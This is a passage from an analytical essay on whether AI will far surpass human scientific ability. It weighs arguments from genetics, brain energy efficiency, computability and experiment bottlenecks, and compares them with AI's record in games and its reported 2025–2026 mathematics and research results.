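The physicist Stephen Hsu argues that even human biology has a lot of unused potential. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he suggests that about 10,000 gene variants each affect cognitive ability slightly, and that their effects roughly add up. An exceptionally clever person has somewhat more of the favourable variants than average, but nobody has anywhere near all of them.

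A toy model shows why the potential looks so large. Suppose there are 10,000 places in the genome where a variant can be favourable or unfavourable, that half of all copies are favourable, and that every favourable copy helps equally. Each person has two copies of each, or 20,000 in total, so the number of favourable copies is like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses:

- mean = 20,000 × ½ = 10,000
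- standard deviation = √(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 71
- distance from the mean to the maximum = 10,000 / 71 ≈ 141 standard deviations

Hsu guesses that John von Neumann was about six standard deviations above average. In this model, that takes only about 424 more favourable copies than average, out of a possible 10,000 more. The perfect combination has never occurred because it is as unlikely as tossing 20,000 heads in a row, a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>6,020</sup>.

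Hsu himself gives a lower maximum in the magazine Nautilus, roughly 100 standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of about 1,600 if the scale went that far. The answer depends heavily on how common the unfavourable variants are. In one of his examples, an average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants out of 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 33 variants. Removing all 1,000 would then raise the person by only 30 standard deviations.

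Breeding supports part of his case by showing that selection can produce individuals far outside the range of the original population. After more than 100 generations of selection, a line of maize bred for high oil and a line bred for low oil differed in oil content by 32 of the original standard deviations. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

However, the hens also show why it's unsafe to extrapolate so far. A hen takes about a day to form an egg, so more favourable variants won't get her to lay ten a day. Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants affect height too, which has a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres among men. By the toy model's arithmetic, the tallest possible man would be almost 10 metres taller than average, and no human heart or skeleton could support him.

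Hsu acknowledges that the evidence that genetic effects simply add up is only suggestive. He points out that variation between people could look additive even if genes interact strongly, because two rare variants seldom occur together in one person. This weakens the extrapolation, because the way a few hundred differences add up in ordinary people doesn't show what would happen if someone changed thousands at once. Some variants that improve test scores may also be harmful in other ways. The figure of 10,000 is uncertain too, because random noise in his data was larger than the signal he was looking for.

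The IQ scale can't describe the result either, because it ranks people against one another, and a score six standard deviations above the mean already corresponds to about one person in a billion. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) criticizes Hsu for predicting IQs of about 1,000 when nobody knows what such a number would mean.

Some combination of existing genetic variants would still probably produce a better scientist than anyone who has lived. Von Neumann's brain was presumably much like other people's in size and energy use, so limits on size and energy don't explain why most people can't do what he did. There is also some evidence that extra ability keeps helping. Hsu cites the psychologist Anne Roe, who tested 64 eminent scientists and found median scores about four standard deviations above the general average.

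In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that natural selection can't produce anything cleverer than humans, because culture now does what selection used to do. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't rule out engineers building something cleverer. The ancient DNA results also make it doubtful that selection stopped as soon as people had culture.

### Whether the brain is near the efficiency limit

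Cannell thinks the brain is slow because computation takes energy. A computer that erases a bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat at room temperature, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Cannell argues that a practical computer needs much more than this to be reliable. He treats each synapse as a tiny device that multiplies numbers, and calculates that doing the brain's multiplications with the same precision would take between 0.1 and 1 watt. He estimates that the wiring needs a similar amount. He puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts, and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

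On this view, the brain could run faster only by using far more power. Cannell estimates that a brain running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts. If AI needs most of the possible hardware improvements just to match us, few will be left to take it rapidly beyond us.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the physics in Cannell's analysis. A computer can recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and it doesn't have to multiply the way a synapse does. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in his analysis. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

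Cannell replied that he meant the limits for conventional computers, and that machines able to recover their energy might never be practical. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the prize contest that grew out of the argument. One of the winners, who used the name spxtr, calculated that a signal in 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat, while Cannell's theory gave a minimum of about 10. The organiser had once given a talk in support of Cannell, but became much more sceptical and thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid.

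Published estimates of how far neural energy use exceeds the Landauer limit differ by a factor of millions. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain's energy use at only 1.26 times the limit, though it calls this a rough reference. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements of a blowfly's vision in which each bit took about 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> joules, about 17 million times the limit. The first estimate covers all the information in the brain's signals, while the second covers only what the fly's cells transmit about the scene in front of it. The physicist Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020).

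Bensinger's claim about science hardly depends on who is right about efficiency. Efficiency is how much thinking a machine gets from each watt, and a machine can use many more watts than a brain. A machine that did better mathematics than von Neumann but needed 10,000 times as much power as his brain would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Cannell agrees that humans are not near the ceiling. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he says his argument doesn't mean that the brain is perfectly optimised for intelligence. He is arguing against the idea that AI could go from human level to vastly beyond it in hours or days. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that all the world's high-end AI chips could do about 10<sup>26</sup> a day. If human level takes 10<sup>26</sup> and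 the next level takes ten times as much, the next level would need every one of those chips for ten days. Companies now have many more chips, so the delay would be shorter, but an AI that improves by training a successor would still have to wait for the training to finish.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* goes further and argues that superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, at least with present technology. It compares the brain's 12 watts with the 21 megawatts of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer. This gap is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon simulate a brain in detail, but AI doesn't have to simulate a brain. Sam Altman said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute.

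### Whether people can already understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program, so no machine can do a computation that we couldn't do in principle. Deutsch thinks explanation is universal in the same way. If he is right, an AI might think faster than us and remember more, but it could never have an idea that we couldn't understand.

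But "enough time" could mean almost any length of time. To produce each word or part of a word, GPT-3 does one multiplication and one addition for nearly every one of its 175 billion weights. Someone doing one of these operations a second by hand would need about 11,000 years to produce a short word. She would have followed every step but might still not know why the model produced that word.

Deutsch could reply that following a program is the wrong comparison, because a good explanation lets people skip most of the steps. Explanations often do this in science, but some truths may have no short explanation. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, they used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians have since simplified the proof, but it still relies on a computer.

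Even if Deutsch is right that people could, given time, understand every discovery a machine made, the machine could still make those discoveries long before people did. If it worked a thousand times as fast as a research community, it would do a century's work in about five weeks. Deutsch's argument therefore limits how different a machine's ideas could be, but it does not contradict Bensinger's claim about performance.

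### Whether "smarter" has a single scale

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a 2022 exchange on Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He accepts general intelligence as a useful summary of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but says it describes differences among humans and can't be extended beyond them. He compares it to an overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but this doesn't tell an engineer how to build a "supervehicle".

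He adds that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, we would have had it since the 1970s, when simple programs could already repeat far longer strings of digits than any person. Those programs did not help to cure cancer. He compares "superintelligence" to "superpowers" in comics. Anyone can imagine Superman and would recognise him, but flying and seeing through walls share no property that a scientist could increase.

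Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues that we don't need a theory of superintelligence to recognise it. His example is a mind whose understanding exceeds von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He sees no reason why such a mind shouldn't be physically possible, since the human brain is under physical constraints and our ancestors had no use for number theory.

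He also imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a machine that can play music, let people talk to friends, order food and do difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably ask why one device should be good at such different things. That would have been a good reason to expect computers to be hard to build, but not to think they were impossible.

Pinker's objection is strong against claims that put a number on intelligence itself, such as Hsu's 100 standard deviations. It's much weaker against Bensinger's claim, which doesn't need one scale for all minds. A machine could outperform human scientists by being better at proving theorems, designing experiments and interpreting data, even if these abilities had nothing in common. But if the abilities are separate, developers may have to improve them one at a time, which would make a sudden jump in all of science less likely.

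### Experiments, chaos and hard problems

Some questions would be difficult for any mind. In the 1960s, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny errors in measuring the weather can grow until they ruin a forecast. If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate will extend a forecast by only 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster. Many meteorologists think detailed forecasts can never reach much beyond two weeks, and a cleverer forecaster can't change this. She can still choose better questions, such as how the average climate will change.

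Other problems are impossible to compute or require too much computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A computer could solve many practical problems by trying every possibility, but the number of possibilities may double with each item added. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that for many of these problems, no method is fast in every case.

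These results describe the worst cases, and science often needs to solve only typical ones. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is one of these hard problems, but by 2006 researchers had found the best route for a case with 85,900 stops. Predicting a protein's shape is just as hard, even in some simplified models, but in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Chaos and computational hardness limit how good any scientist's answers can be, but they don't suggest that the best humans are close to that limit.

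The need for experiments mainly limits how fast science can progress. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. A drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or get worse, however clever its designers are. If a project takes ten years, half spent thinking and half waiting for results, a machine that could think instantly would still need five years.

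Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player who guesses objects one at a time from a list of a million needs about 500,000 guesses on average, while a player whose questions each rule out half the list needs 20. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, but if the machine needed only a fifth as many experiments, and each took as long as before, the ten-year project would take one year.

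How much faster thinking would help a field depends on whether the field lacks evidence or an explanation for evidence it already has. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists detected it in 2012 after building a 27-kilometre accelerator. A faster thinker in 1964 would still have needed the accelerator. But astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and nobody explained why until Albert Einstein did in 1915.

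## How AI compares with humans in games, mathematics and science

In MIRI's essay, Bensinger calls human scientific ability a "narrow target" and expects AI to pass it quickly, whichever human limit matters most. A machine might be faster than us, better at mathematics, easier to improve with extra hardware, or better at designing that hardware. He thinks any one of these advantages would put a human-level AI well ahead, so the AI would have to lack all of them to stay near human level long enough for people to adapt.

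Suppose there are five such advantages, and each has an independent 50% chance of appearing within a year of AI reaching human level. The chance that none appears is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. If one advantage is enough, AI therefore has about a 97% chance of surpassing humans in science that year, but if it needs all five, the chance is only about 3%.

Bensinger can fairly reply that he starts with a system that already matches humans across the hard sciences, so it has no serious weakness to cancel out its strengths. But real AI has developed less evenly, and is far above us at some tasks while still below us at others. If developers fix its last weakness, its other abilities may already be far beyond ours, in which case AI as a whole will never have spent long at human level. People would still have had years of experience with systems that were superhuman at some tasks and poor at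 others, which is roughly what gradualists expect.

### How long AI took to pass us in games

Bensinger expects AI to overtake human science much as it overtook human Go players. He quotes the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which says that within a year AI went from being unable to win a match against the worst professionals to being unbeatable by the best.

Progress has been much slower over the longer record. AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks, including chess and labelling photographs. It gives more detail in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). StarCraft is a fast-moving video game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight.

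| Task | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

AI's progress in Go looks fast only if we start counting from professional level. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, and became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Similar progress in chess took about nine years, from a program's first tournament win against a grandmaster in 1988 to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

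Even if AI improves steadily, whether human level is a narrow target depends on which humans we mean. A chess beginner might have a rating of 800, an ordinary grandmaster 2,500 and the world champion 2,850. A program that gains 40 points a year would take about 51 years to get from beginner to champion, but under nine to get from grandmaster to champion. Similarly, a competent scientist may be close in ability to the best one, though both are far above a schoolchild.

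Bensinger's view of what happens once AI matches the best humans is better supported. In both chess and draughts, programs kept improving after that point. Chess programs passed the human world champion without stalling and are now rated hundreds of points higher. Draughts programs became superhuman in 1994 and improved until 2007, when researchers worked out perfect play, leaving no room for improvement.

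### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Both outputs are useless before training. To choose a move, the program uses the network to look ahead, trying about 800 continuations and concentrating on those that seem most promising. This search corrects some of the network's mistakes, such as favoring a move that loses a piece three turns later.

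The program plays whole games against itself in this way. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the moves the search selected and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading program of the time, after about four hours. Its full training took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

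Science offers few of the conditions that made this possible. A chess program knows exactly what position will follow each move, and every game ends with a clear result. Self-play also gives it an opponent of about the right strength. A chemist has no perfect simulator and no opponent, and may need years to find out whether an idea was any good. A laboratory running 1,000 one-day experiments at a time would need 120 years to complete 44 million.

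Mathematics is more like a game than chemistry is, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. A program can therefore find out whether its proof is correct, much as it can find out whether it has won a game. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to adapt AlphaZero's method to proofs. Together with a geometry program, it reached a silver-medal score on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although people had to translate the problems for it and it took up to three days on some of them. But Lean can't be used to judge which theorems are worth proving.

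### Mathematics from 2025 to December 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the main contest in mathematics for secondary-school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and an answer can be a proof several pages long. According to Scientific American, AI systems failed spectacularly at such problems until 2025. In July of that year, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

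AI moved on to open problems within a year. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. In August, another internal model solved ten open problems in fields from coding theory to group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices, or $200 each. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so these figures fit Bensinger's prediction that finding a capable system would take far more compute than running it.

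In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The model took about 88 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to AI, because two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

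The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or advanced about 9% of the problems. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

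Specialists had left these problems unsolved, so a score of nine per cent is more impressive than it would be on an examination. The more serious doubt is how many of the problems mattered. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, found seven of 30 manuscripts in his field relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures too, which would show much more about what the model can't do.

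One very important result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. For example, suppose we want to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. OpenAI also published a version of the proof that Lean can check.

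### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians knew that the important zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie exactly on the line at ½. One of OpenAI's October results showed that there are none beyond ⅞. Mathematicians had never before ruled out any fixed part of the strip. A lower limit lets them estimate the number of primes more accurately. For primes up to 10<sup>16</sup>, ignoring smaller factors, the error could be around 10<sup>14</sup> with a limit of ⅞, but only about 10<sup>8</sup> with a limit of ½.

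Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, and by the end Claude was far ahead of him. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. On 21 November, independent groups confirmed the proof of the original hypothesis with several proof checkers.

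The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would take about 24 years to finish it. Lean requires far more detail than an ordinary paper, so the proof's length greatly exaggerates how complicated the ideas are, and mathematicians are already trying to extract a shorter version. No human fully understands the proof yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

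The proof's novelty matters to the dispute about what language models lack. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's earlier result on the zeros drew on many ideas people had already toyed with. His first impression was that the full proof was completely different. Byrnes had discounted the results of mid-2026 because experts could follow them with concepts they already had. If Keating's impression holds up, Byrnes will find it harder to discount this proof for the same reason.

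A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, proving the hypothesis won't be an example of something only AI could do. But Masullo would be the only person to have proved it in 167 years, while AI solved hundreds of other open problems in the same few months.

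AI took only 16 months to go from an olympiad gold medal to the Riemann hypothesis. A gifted student usually needs about ten years to go from a medal to the top level of research, and hardly any get there. As with Go, AI's progress looks this fast only because we start counting when it was already near the top. In 1956, a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, but AI took another 68 years to win even a silver medal.

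### A less even record in research

Other kinds of research are harder to score. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is measured mostly on software work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

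METR also tested models on tasks that require more judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect this pattern if much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, which works best where software can check the answer.

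Work inside AI companies is less tidy than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

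These figures suggest that OpenAI's agents complete half of tasks lasting two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Much of the gap may come from how METR counts human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or contractor, rather than for someone who already knows the project. An expert can sometimes be ten times as fast.

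*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, estimates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while forecasts based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can manage has been growing much more slowly than METR's rate, which would close a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, in a year and a half. If he is right, the usual charts overstate how good AI is at research now and how quickly it will take over.

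People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. Yet 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, so AI can already be more useful than a colleague even if it can't do the colleague's whole job.

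AI can also be compared with humans in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 improvements that average about 4% each. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1%. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to speed up the training further, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two improved the speed by 1% and 1.5%, and no model was better value than people on a budget above about $3,300. Newer models might do much better. The 82 improvements also illustrate Hanson's point that small insights can add up to a lot, though the contestants did not invent the Transformer they started from.

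The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is mostly secret. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mainly because of AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

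In the natural sciences, AI that helps with the thinking may just move the bottleneck to testing. A laboratory with twice as many hypotheses but the same equipment won't make twice as many discoveries.

### Which forecasts did well

People who expected AI to struggle with advanced mathematics predicted badly. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The speed of progress surprised even Yudkowsky and Christiano. In early 2022, neither thought AI was likely to win an olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

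Forecasts that extended recent trends did better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from early 2026, describes a prediction that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. When a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, the forecaster decided the prediction was too low. METR's figure of 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that the original prediction was about right.

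Bensinger was right that humans are not near the ceiling in at least one science, and that AI would not stop at our level once it got there. He also pictured a single system overtaking us in all the sciences at once, which has not happened so far. AI went far ahead in mathematics while it still needed close supervision in its own developers' laboratories. MIRI's essay also quotes Soares, who wrote in 2021 that "good" programming and theorem proving would be very close to full AGI. AI can now do both. If AGI follows in the next year or two, he will look prescient, but if the remaining weaknesses last much longer, the gap was wider than he thought.

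Developers took a route closer to the one Christiano and Pope expected. They scaled up language models, added reinforcement learning, and sold many useful versions along the way, without a cheap new paradigm. Epoch AI found, however, that progress became faster after the first reasoning models. Byrnes had expected language models to stay near existing human knowledge. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against that, at least where a computer can check the answer.

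Christiano expects AI to develop gradually, but he is still worried. He is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself when he said in November that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is still an unusual view, even among people who worry about AI.

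None of this rules out the simple core that Byrnes is looking for. He expected it to take between 5 and 25 years from 2025, so its absence in 2026 is very weak evidence against it. The success of a method that uses a lot of computation also doesn't show that every method must. Deep Blue became the best chess player in the world in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, using rules that people had largely written. Twenty years later, AlphaZero used a very different method, examined only about 60,000 positions a second, and was far stronger.

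Developments in chess since AlphaZero support Byrnes's view less. AlphaZero was expensive to train, and it did not make conventional search programs obsolete. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their search program, which made it much stronger, and it still runs on an ordinary computer.
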